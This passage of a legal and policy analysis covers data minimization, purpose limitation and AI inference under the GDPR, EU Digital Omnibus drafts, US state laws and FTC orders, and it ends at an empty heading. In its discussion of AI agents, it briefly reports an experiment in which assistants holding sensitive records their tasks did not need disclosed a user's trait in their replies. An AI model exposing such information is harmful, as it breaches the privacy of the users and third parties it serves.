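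The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on web scraping ask companies to consider synthetic data first, define precisely what they want to collect, and exclude certain categories of data. Companies should skip websites that by their nature contain such data or that clearly object to scraping. After collection, they could filter out items with a recognizable format, replace real data with synthetic data where feasible, and anonymize or pseudonymize the rest. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* points out that large training sets remain legal. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) reports that the board calls minimization a "major challenge" for scrapers but applies it at every stage, from before collection to the model's output.

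Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, finds a gap between the limits the draft acknowledges and the requirements it sets. A company that scrapes the open web has to set its filters before it can know whose data it will find. It also cannot truly delete a person's data from a trained model, and output filters only stop the data from showing. In the firm's view, compliance amounts to documenting careful effort, whether or not that effort made the data less intrusive.

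The anonymization tests support this criticism. A filter that looks for recognizable formats can catch an identity number but not a remark about a hook turn. The draft also protects people whose data is in the training set more than it protects people a model later profiles. Even if every name were removed from the training text, the model would still learn how slang relates to home towns.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has more direct influence than most regulators because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters there. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes how it supervised AI products from 2021 to 2025. Companies voluntarily discuss a product with the regulator before launch, so it can press for changes before the product uses anyone's data. Woollacott (2026) writes in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant'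 increase in AI-related engagements* that the regulator says it has secured significant improvements in compliance and expects more cases involving AI agents. According to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, Meta and LinkedIn had to add minimization measures, clearer information and protections for minors when they used Europeans' data to train generative AI.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (December 4, 2026) disclosed that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that users' agents could read. The regulator told them this would break the GDPR, and they agreed not to do it. People who write to an agent's user are especially exposed because they probably don't know that an agent is reading their messages. The commitment keeps those messages out of training data, but the agent can still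 read them and draw conclusions for its user.

### Maryland's stricter test

Most American states with a minimization rule tie it to purposes the company has disclosed, so a company can collect more by disclosing more. CIPL (2025), a paper from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, lists 16 such states and one exception, Maryland, which limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a specific product or service the consumer requested. Other states and Congress have considered Maryland's standard and so far rejected it.

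Maryland's rule would restrict a shop like Target more than the GDPR's text does, because the customer's request sets the purpose. A woman who buys lotion has not asked for a profile, so the shop would struggle to justify buying her job history. In the earlier mailing-list example, losing such extra data cut the number of pregnant women on the list from 600 to 300. But the shop needs a record of the lotion purchase to handle payment and refunds, and the model can infer pregnancy from that record. Even a strict collection rule leaves those 300 women on the list unless another rule stops the shop from reusing its purchase records.

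### A flexible reading or a strict default

CIPL, a think tank within the law firm Hunton with funding from the firm and more than 85 member companies, wants regulators to read minimization flexibly. In its view, the principle forbids unnecessary data but sets no limit on quantity. It proposes a five-step test in which a company defines its purpose and how it will measure success, considers less intrusive alternatives, shows that it needs the chosen amount of data, limits retention, and reviews its decisions. As an example of unnecessary data, CIPL cites a French case in which a pharmaceutical company wanted the records of all active patients at the clinics in a prostate cancer research project. Most of those patients did not have the disease, and the regulator refused.

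Leysen and colleagues' results support part of this. Users with similar histories needed very different amounts of data, so a fixed limit for everyone would be arbitrary. CIPL is also right that deleting a sensitive field can backfire. An employer that removes race from its hiring data may leave proxies that let a model discriminate, while losing the data it needs to check whether the model does.

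But the same results show that the test may do little to restrict a company that sets its own target. If EASE's owner insisted on perfect quality, it could justify keeping about 98% of the data. None of the five steps requires a company to measure what its data reveal, although CIPL separately recommends automated risk measurement. Aslam and colleagues' comparison shows that such measurement is practical and can change the decision, since the comparison favors blurring people over discarding frames.

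CIPL's case for long retention is weaker. CIPL argues that data which seems unnecessary at first may later prove essential for accuracy or fairness. That is true, but seemingly harmless data may also later reveal an illness. Both arguments get stronger as models improve, and when a company keeps everything, the people in its records bear the risk of what the data may reveal.

In *Data Minimization is Imperative for the Age of AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the security expert Bruce Schneier propose that companies be allowed to collect and use only the data strictly necessary for a task the user has specified and authorized. Exceptions would require demonstrably informed consent, which a few clicks on a notice would not provide. They argue that agents are more intrusive than browsers or phones because agents work unsupervised, retain information across tasks and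 pass work to other agents. Law firms, hospitals and banks already insist on such limits when they buy agents, while consumers are told to hand over everything.

Their article is an opinion piece without measurements, but Huang and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing the proposal. The assistants held sensitive records that their tasks did not require, and some of their replies revealed the trait. A rule of strict necessity would have withheld the records and prevented that exposure. For agents, then, limiting access by task can prevent exposure that remains possible when only the name of a condition is deleted.

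The proposal is harder to apply to broad tasks. Someone who asks an agent to manage her inbox has authorized it to read nearly every message, including those from friends who never agreed to this. Developers can build software that fetches personal records only when a request calls for them, but Staab and colleagues found no such system with a formal guarantee, and they describe how to choose the smallest set of records that is sufficient as an open problem.

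The two camps agree on security. CIPL accepts that holding less data gives attackers less to steal, and Frischmann and Schneier write that there is no better protection against theft than deletion. Better inference does not eliminate this benefit. A thief who finds no medical file may still guess at an illness from stolen receipts, but the guess is less useful than a diagnosis, and no model can infer a card number or the exact words of a deleted message from someone's shopping. Deletion does not protect data when copies survive, whether in another company's files or in a model that memorized the text before its owner deleted it.

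## Purpose limitation: who may combine, train on and reuse data

Purpose limitation can forbid a shop from using its purchase records to guess which customers are pregnant, even if it needs those records for payments and refunds. Unlike deleting a field, this protection does not weaken as models get better at guessing, because the reuse is unlawful however accurate the guess is. But companies write their own purpose statements, and outsiders can rarely see what they do with data they already have.

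### The compatibility test

The table applies the five factors in Article 6(4) of the GDPR to the shop and to a forum that wants to train a language model on posts from 2012.

| Factor | Shop estimates pregnancy from receipts | Forum trains a model on old posts |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the original purpose | Weak, since refunds don't require it | Weak, since people posted to talk to each other |
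| Context of collection | Shoppers would not expect it | Writers in 2012 would not have expected it |
| Nature of the data | The result concerns health | Some posts mention illness, religion or politics |
| Consequences for the people in the data | Coupons could reveal a pregnancy to her family | Usually small, unless the model repeats a post |
| Safeguards | Customer numbers instead of names | Removing names, filtering out sensitive posts |

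The shop would probably fail the test. It can avoid the test by naming "personalized offers" as a purpose when it first collects the data, because the estimate is then arguably not a new use. It would still need a legal basis for that purpose, such as consent.

The forum has a better chance, mainly because the fourth factor covers only harm to the people whose data it reuses. One post barely changes a large model, so its writer can seldom point to any harm. If a landlord later uses the model to estimate the income of an applicant whose data the forum never held, the harm to that applicant does not count.

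A developer might instead call training a statistical use, which the GDPR treats as compatible with the purpose the data was collected for. Recital 162, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, limits this exception to aggregate results that nobody uses to support measures or decisions about a particular person. The exception could therefore cover learning that pregnant women buy lotion, but not using that finding to score an individual customer.

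### Purpose limitation for models

General-purpose models also make it hard to specify a purpose, because the developer of a language model cannot list everything customers will do with it. The French regulator, CNIL, accepts a description of the type of system and its foreseeable capabilities as the purpose. That is realistic, but a purpose such as "a language model that can summarize, translate and answer questions" does not rule out using the model to infer someone's religion.

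The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose regulating the trained model itself. In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024) and a later article, they argue that whoever trains a model should have to define its purpose, and that nobody should be allowed to use it for anything else. In their main example, researchers train a model on patients' data to predict psychiatric conditions. The patients agreed to medical research, but if the finished model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not restrict its sale. An insurer could then use it to score customers, or an employer to screen applicants.

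The proposal would close the gap in the fourth factor, since it protects people who were never in the training data. It would also matter in practice if a hospital's specialized model could reliably tell healthy speakers from ill ones by voice. No general-purpose model could do so in Wang and colleagues' tests, so keeping the hospital's model from employers would deny them an ability they couldn't get by renting a general-purpose one.

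One objection is that the law already covers an employer who runs the model on an applicant's voice. This processes the applicant's personal data, so the employer needs a legal basis and, for health data, an exception to the general ban. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to intervene earlier because they think that possessing such a model is itself a source of power. They have a point about enforcement, since one sale can lead to thousands of separate uses that a regulator would have to find.

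The EU's AI Act also uses intended purpose. A company that repurposes an ordinary AI system for a high-risk use, such as hiring, takes on the legal duties of its provider. This makes the new use more burdensome but doesn't ban it.

Purpose limitation suits a hospital's diagnostic tool much better than a general-purpose model such as a chatbot. A narrow purpose would rule out most of a general-purpose model's value, while a broad one would permit almost any inference. Developers also can't control a model once they have published its weights, the numbers that make it work.

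### Keeping datasets apart

Rules against combining data limit inference by restricting which records a model can use together. In the earlier shop example, adding one strong signal from a purchased outside file raised the probability that a customer was pregnant from 20% to 55%. If the law keeps the two files apart, a better model may still extract more from the shop's own records, but it can't use what is only in the other file.

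The leading European case began in February 2019, when Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta's data terms. To join Facebook, people had to let the company collect data about them from its other services, such as Instagram, and from outside websites and apps that used its tools. The company linked this data to their Facebook accounts. Meta challenged the order, and a German court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice.

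In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023), the Court held that a competition authority may consider GDPR breaches when examining whether a dominant company has abused its position, if it cooperates with the data protection regulators. Meta could rely on its contract with users only for processing that was objectively indispensable to the service, and the Court doubted that personalized content met this standard. Meta's interest in personalized advertising could not override users' rights without their consent. Users had to be able to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up Facebook, although Meta could, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent service that didn't involve those uses.

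The Court also held that linking a person's account to their visits to sites connected with, for example, health or politics can count as processing sensitive data. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when collecting them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing such data, unless an exception applies. This is a serious problem for developers who copy text from the web in bulk.

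*Schrems v Meta*, decided in October 2024, concerned an inference. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, regularly saw Facebook ads aimed at gay people, although he had not stated his sexual orientation on his profile. According to the facts before the Court, the ads were based on an analysis of interests, not directly on anyone's orientation. Schrems had mentioned his orientation once at a public panel discussion in Vienna.

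The Court held that data minimization bars a platform from combining and analyzing all the data it obtains about a person for targeted advertising with no limit on time or type of data. It also held that even if Schrems had made his sexual orientation public at the panel, that did not allow Meta to process other data about it from outside apps and websites for personalized ads. The ruling therefore limits how much data a company may accumulate for one purpose, even if it never uses the data for another. But the Court set no maximum period and left national courts to decide how much is too much.

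The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from one of their core services with data from other services unless the user consents. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between consenting and paying for a service without ads.

The rule against combining data may not restrict training. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts. Meta put posts from Facebook and Instagram into one training set, but the court did not consider this a combination because Meta was not joining the two services' data on any particular user. Although the decision was preliminary, its reasoning fits how inference works. A ban on linking data protects the person a company wants to profile, but it does much less to stop a model from learning general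 patterns from many people's data.

### American orders against brokers and models

The United States has no general rule of purpose limitation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has used this power against companies that collect people's locations for one purpose and use them for another.

InMarket, which settled with the FTC in January 2024, ran one app that gave shopping rewards and another that kept shopping lists. It asked for users' locations to run these features and, according to the FTC, did not tell them that it would combine the data with other information for advertising. It also received locations from more than 300 apps made by other companies. InMarket sorted people into almost 2,000 groups, including "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". The settlement bars InMarket from selling or licensing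 precise location data. It also required the company to delete the locations it had collected and any products made from them, unless it obtained consent or made the data non-identifying.

An order to delete only raw data would let a company keep using the models it had built from that data. If Target had deleted its baby registry but kept the program built from it, the company could still have scored every other shopper. The FTC has therefore ordered some companies to delete models as well. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used millions of faces from customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, which it sold to other businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those pictures.

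European regulators have a similar power. The EDPB wrote in a December 2024 opinion that regulators may order a company to erase a model built on unlawfully processed data if a milder measure would not work. But under the same opinion, if the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer covers its operation, even if the training was unlawful.

Forcing a company to delete a model takes away what the company gained and warns other companies. How much it reduces inference depends on how easily the model can be replaced. A broker may need years of location records to rebuild its product, but a shop that has to delete a model for predicting pregnancy can ask a language model which purchases suggest that a customer is pregnant.

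### What EU governments want for AI training

The member states' position on the Digital Omnibus, agreed on October 21, 2026, would give AI developers more room. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes a new Article 88bis that would allow companies to process personal data when they develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Under this existing legal basis, a company can use data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate aim and people's own interests do not outweigh that aim. Many developers already rely on it. The new article would confirm that they may, and it would keep the balancing test. (A separate provision would treat pseudonymized data as non-personal for recipients who can't identify anyone from it.)

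The exception for sensitive data is narrower. Cornelißen reports that a training set may contain such data only if it is incidental and residual and the company did not set out to collect it. A company that finds sensitive data must delete it. If that is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June 22, sets out the same sequence in more detail in a proposed Article 9(5). Companies would first have to try to avoid sensitive data, for example by filtering it out during collection. The exception would not cover sensitive data that a system receives once it is in use, so it would not justify processing what users type about their health. It also would not apply if the company needs the sensitive data for its purpose.

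But the June draft also excuses a company from deletion if the effort would be "manifestly disproportionate", for instance if it had to re-engineer the model. Cornelißen's summary of the October position mentions only technical impossibility. The difference matters because retraining a model without certain records is almost always possible but very expensive. If the October text keeps the exception for disproportionate effort, developers will probably use it often, and protection will depend on output controls.

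The exception would solve a problem for developers. A large collection of web text will almost certainly contain someone's diagnosis or political opinion. Under the strict reading in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, that could make the whole collection unlawful.

Even full compliance would do little to limit inference, for the same reason as with the EDPB's draft on scraping. The duty to keep sensitive data out of outputs covers people in the training data, but not someone whose purchases a user later submits to the model.

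### The dispute over the AI clause

*AI* (2026), from noyb, the privacy group Schrems founded, calls the position "digital expropriation". The group argues that the text would automatically make processing for AI lawful, and that companies could use almost any personal data collected over the past decades, including data on people who have never been their customers.

That overstates the rule. Cornelißen and Rudl (2026) report in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Article 6, with its balancing test, remains the legal basis. In an earlier statement, *KI* (2026), noyb more plausibly predicts that the balance would favor AI in almost every case. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, likewise warns in *The Digital Omnibus* that a special rule for AI could create a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable.

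The group's complaint about the safeguards is more convincing. The Council's text refers to the right to object in Article 21 and to companies' general duty to comply, but noyb points out that both would apply anyway. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* reports that the Commission's original proposal included an unconditional right to object. That is stronger than Article 21, under which people generally have to give reasons connected with their own situation, and a company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds.

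Supporters of the package include Ireland's minister for European affairs, Thomas Byrne, whom White quotes as expecting it to lower compliance costs and increase competitiveness. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* points out that in many decisions, regulators have already accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI. The newspaper argues that without an explicit rule, European companies and their investors face a risk that foreign competitors do not.

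The argument from certainty is reasonable, but the competitiveness argument is weaker because the GDPR also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. And noyb objects that the main beneficiaries would be the American companies that already hold the most data. It is unclear how much certainty the new wording would provide. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank that welcomes other parts of the package, criticizes the vague phrase "where appropriate" and the undefined term "operation" of AI.

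Neither side settles what would happen to purpose limitation. A legal basis and a compatible purpose are separate requirements, and under the Council of the EU's June draft, the GDPR's other provisions would still apply when a company relies on legitimate interest. On that wording, a platform that wanted to train on messages from 2012 would still have to pass the compatibility test. However, the draft would also treat reuse for research or statistics as compatible, regardless of the factors in Article 6(4). The research would have to be independent and contribute to general knowledge, but its results could be used commercially. AI developers would therefore have a strong incentive to present training as research.

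### Where the proposal stands

The governments have changed their minds before. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that they opposed the clause on legitimate interest in April 2026. By June the clause was out of the main text. Guerry's *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) reports that Ireland, which has chaired the negotiations since July, put it back. Critics consider Ireland too close to the technology companies based there. The Irish presidency replied that it wants to cut administrative burdens while fully upholding privacy.

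Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that a first attempt at agreement failed on October 7. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position two weeks later, but noyb counts Germany among the supporters. These accounts could both be partly right, because Guerry describes Germany as informally backing the AI clause, and Germany's objections to the package included the rules on cookies and trade secrets.

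None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. A joint draft report from two parliamentary committees largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But the camps in Parliament were still far apart in October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

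### When one company already has enough data

Limits on combining data do little when the data from a single service reveals enough. AutoProfiler inferred about 86 traits per person from Reddit posts alone. An AI assistant may have its user's messages, calendar and travel plans, all of which it needs to do its work. Its provider doesn't need outside data to infer an illness, and "personal assistance" is a broad enough purpose to cover many inferences. If the user asks for a restaurant that suits her diet, working out what she can eat is part of the service.

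Purpose limitation can still restrict how the provider uses what it infers. Using an inference to choose a restaurant serves the original purpose, but selling it to an insurer does not. The rule is therefore better at preventing companies from using an inference in another part of someone's life than at preventing them from making it.

Purpose limits matter even for simple facts such as phone numbers. Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target particular people. In 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million to settle the American government's case. A ban on collecting these details would have weakened account security, so only a limit on their use could protect both security and privacy.

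Enforcement is the principle's main weakness. Customers can see when a shop unlawfully asks about pregnancy on a form, but if it unlawfully estimates pregnancy from purchase records, the only evidence may be in its own computer logs. European regulators can demand records and inspect a company's systems, and most companies must keep a list of their processing purposes. A regulator could compare that list with logs showing which staff or programs used the purchase records, which would expose a weekly job that calculates pregnancy scores. It would be harder to detect an employee asking a chatbot connected to the same database which customers might soon need a pram, unless the company also stores the questions.

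Examining a finished model is a less promising way to find out what data it was trained on. Researchers have developed tests for whether a particular text was in the training data, but Duan and colleagues reported in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that these tests barely beat random guessing in most settings. So a regulator who suspects a company of training on private messages will usually need the company's training records.

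Most of the known cases came to light in other ways. Meta described its data collection in its terms, and Schrems noticed the ads. Twitter disclosed its own breach in 2019, and NBC News reported on Ever's facial recognition before the FTC acted. A company that keeps an inference to itself is less likely to be caught, so these cases are weak evidence of how common breaches are.

Regulators could look for visible effects more systematically by setting up pairs of test customers whose shopping histories are the same except that one includes products that suggest a pregnancy. They could then compare the offers the two receive. A shop that mixed its baby coupons with unrelated ones, as Target did, would be harder to catch because regulators would need many pairs to find the pattern.

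## Laws that treat an inference as personal data or forbid it

A shop that marks a customer as probably pregnant has created new information about her. Lawmakers can give her rights over that information, as they do over her address, or forbid the shop to make the inference. Either rule applies to the inference itself, so it doesn't matter that nobody asked her about pregnancy. Privacy laws in Europe and some American states give people rights over inferences, while the EU's AI Act forbids a few kinds.

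### Rights over a conclusion

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, whatever its origin. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script. A narrower ruling in 2014 held that an official's legal analysis of a residence permit application was not the applicant's personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. A pregnancy estimate is closer to the examiner's comments because it describes the customer herself.

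Under California's privacy statute, an inference is personal information if a company draws it "to create a profile about a consumer", for example of her preferences or behavior. In a March 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that companies must show people the inferences that the companies produced themselves, even if they worked from public records, which the statute otherwise excludes. A company may keep its algorithm secret, but to withhold an inference it must show that an exception applies. The rule doesn't cover inferences that aren't used to build a profile, such as a full postal code that a company works out to deliver a parcel.

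Colorado's rules, in force since July 2023, require a company to get consent for "sensitive data inferences", which are conclusions it uses to indicate someone's race or ethnicity, religion, health, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. Jennifer Dickey, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of deducing a person's religion from location data that show a visit to a mosque. The company can go without consent only if the person is over 13, the purpose is obvious from the context, and the company deletes the data and the inference within 24 hours, shares neither and uses them for nothing else.

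| | EU | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the inference | Yes, with limits to protect trade secrets and other people | Yes, including inferences the company made itself | Yes, including marketing profiles |
| Correct it | Yes, if it is inaccurate | Yes, if it is inaccurate | Yes, if it is inaccurate |
| Delete it | Yes, on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing | No, because the right covers only data collected from the person | Yes |
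| Extra rule if it is sensitive | Banned unless an exception applies | Person can limit its use | Consent, with the 24-hour exception |

The right to correct an inference is weak because an estimate is hard to prove wrong. A customer can prove that her address is wrong, but an estimate that she had a 55% chance of being pregnant was not necessarily a mistake, even if she isn't. Holder notes that no organization can be completely certain that an inference is true. The right to deletion is also weak, because a shop that keeps the receipts can calculate the same estimate again the next day. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, a commentary in the California Law Review on an article about data brokers, argues that opt-out and deletion rights give individuals a task that the brokers' system makes impossible.

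These rights also depend on the company knowing whom an inference concerns. Dickey imagines that Alice shares data from a wearable device, which helps a model find a raised cancer risk in her ZIP code. An insurer may then screen her neighbor Bob more closely, though he never received a privacy notice. Dickey overstates Bob's difficulty a little, because an insurer that screens him by name holds data about him, which he can ask to see. But he has no rights over Alice's data or the pattern the model learned from it, and he would need to suspect the insurer before he thought of asking.

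### When ordinary data reveal a sensitive trait

The GDPR gives extra protection to data "revealing" a sensitive trait, and the Court of Justice has read that word broadly. In Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the head of a publicly funded environmental organization in Lithuania had refused to file a declaration of private interests. An anti-corruption law required the authorities to publish such declarations online, including the name of the person's partner. The Court held that publishing the partner's name amounts to processing sensitive data, because a reader can deduce sexual orientation from it.

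That deduction takes one step and is nearly always right. Later rulings went further. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court said the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (October 2024), it held that an online order for medicines sold only in pharmacies is health data, even if the medicines need no prescription and the customer may be buying for someone else.

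The European Commission considered reversing this line of cases. Privacy groups that analyzed a leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 said it would have limited the special protection to data that directly reveal a trait. Receipts that suggest a pregnancy would then have been ordinary data, however strongly they suggested it. The published proposal dropped the change, as Brandstätter (2025) reported on the day of publication in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*. The Commission instead proposed two new exceptions to the ban, one for AI and one for biometric checks that the person controls.

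### Solove's dilemma

The Court's reading closes a loophole but makes the protected category very large. Solove (2026) argues in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* that lawmakers face a problem whether or not they recognize inferences. If the law ignores them, a company barred from asking about religion can infer it from what people eat and where they live. If the law counts them, almost any data could be sensitive, and a grocer would need explicit consent to keep a list of purchases.

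Solove also thinks that inference makes consent meaningless, because the inferred fact isn't covered by the privacy notice. This is too sweeping as a description of the GDPR, which requires companies to explain their purposes and to tell people about data they didn't get from them. But even with a complete notice, nobody could tell in advance which data need protecting, because innocuous data can yield unexpected conclusions, as Solow-Niederman (2022) argues in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*.

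To show how much models can infer, Solove cites an overview of 327 studies and reports accuracies of 65% for drug use, 85% for political party and 95% for race. These figures come from the 2013 study of Facebook Likes and are ranking scores, not percentages of users labeled correctly. A long list of traits that have been inferred from some kind of data also doesn't show that a particular record reveals them, as Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue in defending data categories.

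In Europe, though, the second half of the dilemma doesn't depend on accurate models. If even an incorrect inference can bring data under the ban, records of grocery purchases can become sensitive data however poor the model is.

### Intent, context and probability

California partly avoids the dilemma by looking at intent. People can limit a company's use of their sensitive data only if the company handles it to infer characteristics about them. This right doesn't apply when a grocer records a sale of kosher meat for its accounts, but it does if the grocer uses the sale to label the customer as Jewish. The distinction holds even as models get better at inference. But intent can change after the data are collected, a thief has different intentions from the grocer, and regulators have to find out what the company intended. The EU's Court of Justice rejected intent as a condition in *Meta v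 Bundeskartellamt*, presumably because the person is equally exposed whatever the company intends.

Another solution is to consider the context. A restaurant needs a customer's request for a kosher meal to prepare her food, and she knows that. If the restaurant passes the request to an advertiser, it reveals her religion to someone who has no such need. Colorado's exception works roughly this way, since it depends on whether the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer. The exception is harder to apply to a new service such as an AI assistant, because people don't yet have settled expectations about what it will infer about them.

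A third reply is to require a minimum probability before treating data as sensitive. Guidance from Britain's data protection regulator distinguishes between inferences a company can draw with reasonable certainty and educated guesses. This keeps most grocery purchases out of the sensitive category, but more data can become sensitive as models improve. In the earlier invented example, an older model estimated a 20% chance of pregnancy from receipts without the lotion purchase, and a better model estimated 42%. With a 40% threshold, the same receipts would have become sensitive data when the shop upgraded its software.

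A threshold also exempts some harmful uses. At a threshold of 50%, the earlier mailing list of 1,000 names could count as ordinary data, though it exposes 300 pregnant women. The problem is worse for rare traits, because even with a fairly accurate test, the share of flagged people who have the trait can fall far below the threshold.

The British guidance considers both probability and intent. An educated guess counts as sensitive if a company deliberately makes it in order to treat people differently. This seems to be the best available approach. Grocery receipts stay ordinary data until somebody searches them for signs of religion, and a company can't excuse the search by pointing out that it was inaccurate. The drawback is that stored receipts get less protection before anyone searches them, even though a search may be hard to detect afterwards.

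### How better models make more data personal

Progress in AI extends the range of data that the law treats as personal. The GDPR applies if someone can identify a person by means "reasonably likely to be used". Under the Court's test, as summarized in a draft recital in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), a means doesn't count if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality, because the law prohibits identifying the person or because doing so would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labor.

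Lermen and colleagues' experiments showed that language models reduce all three. An archive of pseudonymous posts that a researcher could plausibly treat as anonymous in 2015 may therefore be personal data now, even though the text hasn't changed. Under the GDPR's explanatory text, companies should take technological developments into account. Better models therefore make deleting a field less protective, but they also bring more datasets under the GDPR's other rules. Those rules help less if the researcher has already published the archive, because nobody can recall the copies.

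Whether data is personal depends as much on whose means of identifying people count as on how good those means are. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice considered comments that shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank had sent to the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that winds up failing banks. The agency replaced the names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. It kept the key linking codes to names, and it hadn't told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive anything.

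The Court held that an opinion relates to the person who expresses it, so the comments were personal data for the agency. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no realistic way to identify the writers. Wery (2025), in *Pseudonymisation*, describes this as data losing their personal status for the recipient. The agency still had to tell the writers that Deloitte would receive their comments, because that duty arises when an organization collects the data and depends on whether that organization can identify the people concerned.

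A recipient's ability to identify people is also much less stable than it was. The comments were free text, and people who write about losing money in a bank may mention a job, a town or the size of a holding. If those details match something online, a recipient with a language model could identify some of the writers without the key. Whether it could identify enough of them to matter would depend on the texts, and nobody has published a test of this on these comments.

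### The Council's article on pseudonymized data

The European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organization that couldn't identify anyone from it, even if a later recipient could, Alex LaCasse reported for the IAPP. The EU's data protection authorities objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". EU governments deleted the proposed change in February 2026.

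They added an article on pseudonymization instead, Article 29a. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), explains the first version. The article's first paragraph moves existing explanatory text on identifiability into the law itself. The next two require the European Data Protection Board to issue an opinion, following up on *SRB*, on when pseudonymization effectively stops outsiders from identifying people. A June draft added a paragraph on passing pseudonymized data to others. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the October position still has new wording on pseudonymization and on when someone counts as identifiable. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* describes the position's aim as making AI training easier.

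In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) criticizes the May version for letting regulators define the limits of their own jurisdiction. The Board would have 12 months after the law takes effect to deliver its opinion, and EU courts generally won't review such opinions because they aren't binding. In its March comments, Germany called it "crucial" to put the *SRB* ruling in the binding part of the law.

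Barczentewicz's point about accountability is reasonable. But the cost of identification is falling so fast that a fixed definition of what a recipient can identify would soon be outdated, and an opinion is easier to revise than a statute. Negotiations have not yet begun, so the opinion is unlikely before 2028, and the models it has to assess will have changed by then.

The May text also contained a recital telling organizations to consider their "actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities", which Barczentewicz welcomes as a defense against hypothetical risks. But it may have the opposite effect, because a small firm without a data scientist can now rent the technical capability, which makes a once hypothetical risk actual. The word "legal" helps such a firm somewhat, since a statutory ban on re-identification counts in its favor, but the ban would not stop someone who steals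 the data.

### The right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt think that existing rights don't go far enough even when they apply. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they describe inferences as "economy class" personal data, because people can see and challenge them less easily than the data they supplied. They propose a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify and support important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to justify three things:

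1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person affected could then challenge the inference afterwards.

An employer that wanted to judge its staff's stress from their voices would have trouble with all three. It would have to explain why recorded calls are a fair source and why stress is relevant to, say, promotion. It would also have to show that the inference is reliable, despite results such as El-Tawil and colleagues', whose model had almost no agreement with what speakers said they felt. Unlike the GDPR's right to correction, the right wouldn't require the employee to prove how stressed she really was.

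"Acceptable" has no agreed meaning, so courts would have to define it case by case. Wachter and Mittelstadt also acknowledge conflicts with trade secrets and freedom of expression. A company that fails the reliability test can pass it by collecting more data, which data minimization is supposed to prevent. As models improve, more inferences will pass that test, so only the two vaguer tests could block an inference that is accurate but unwelcome.

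No legislature has adopted the whole right, but parts of it exist in lending law. Germany's data protection statute already required credit scores to rest on relevant data and a scientifically recognized statistical method. The EU's new consumer credit directive, which began to apply in November 2026, bars lenders from using sensitive data or social networks to assess whether a borrower can repay. This resembles the first test, with the legislature deciding in advance which data are unacceptable. The GDPR mentions "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" for profiling, but only in its explanatory preamble.

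### What the AI Act forbids

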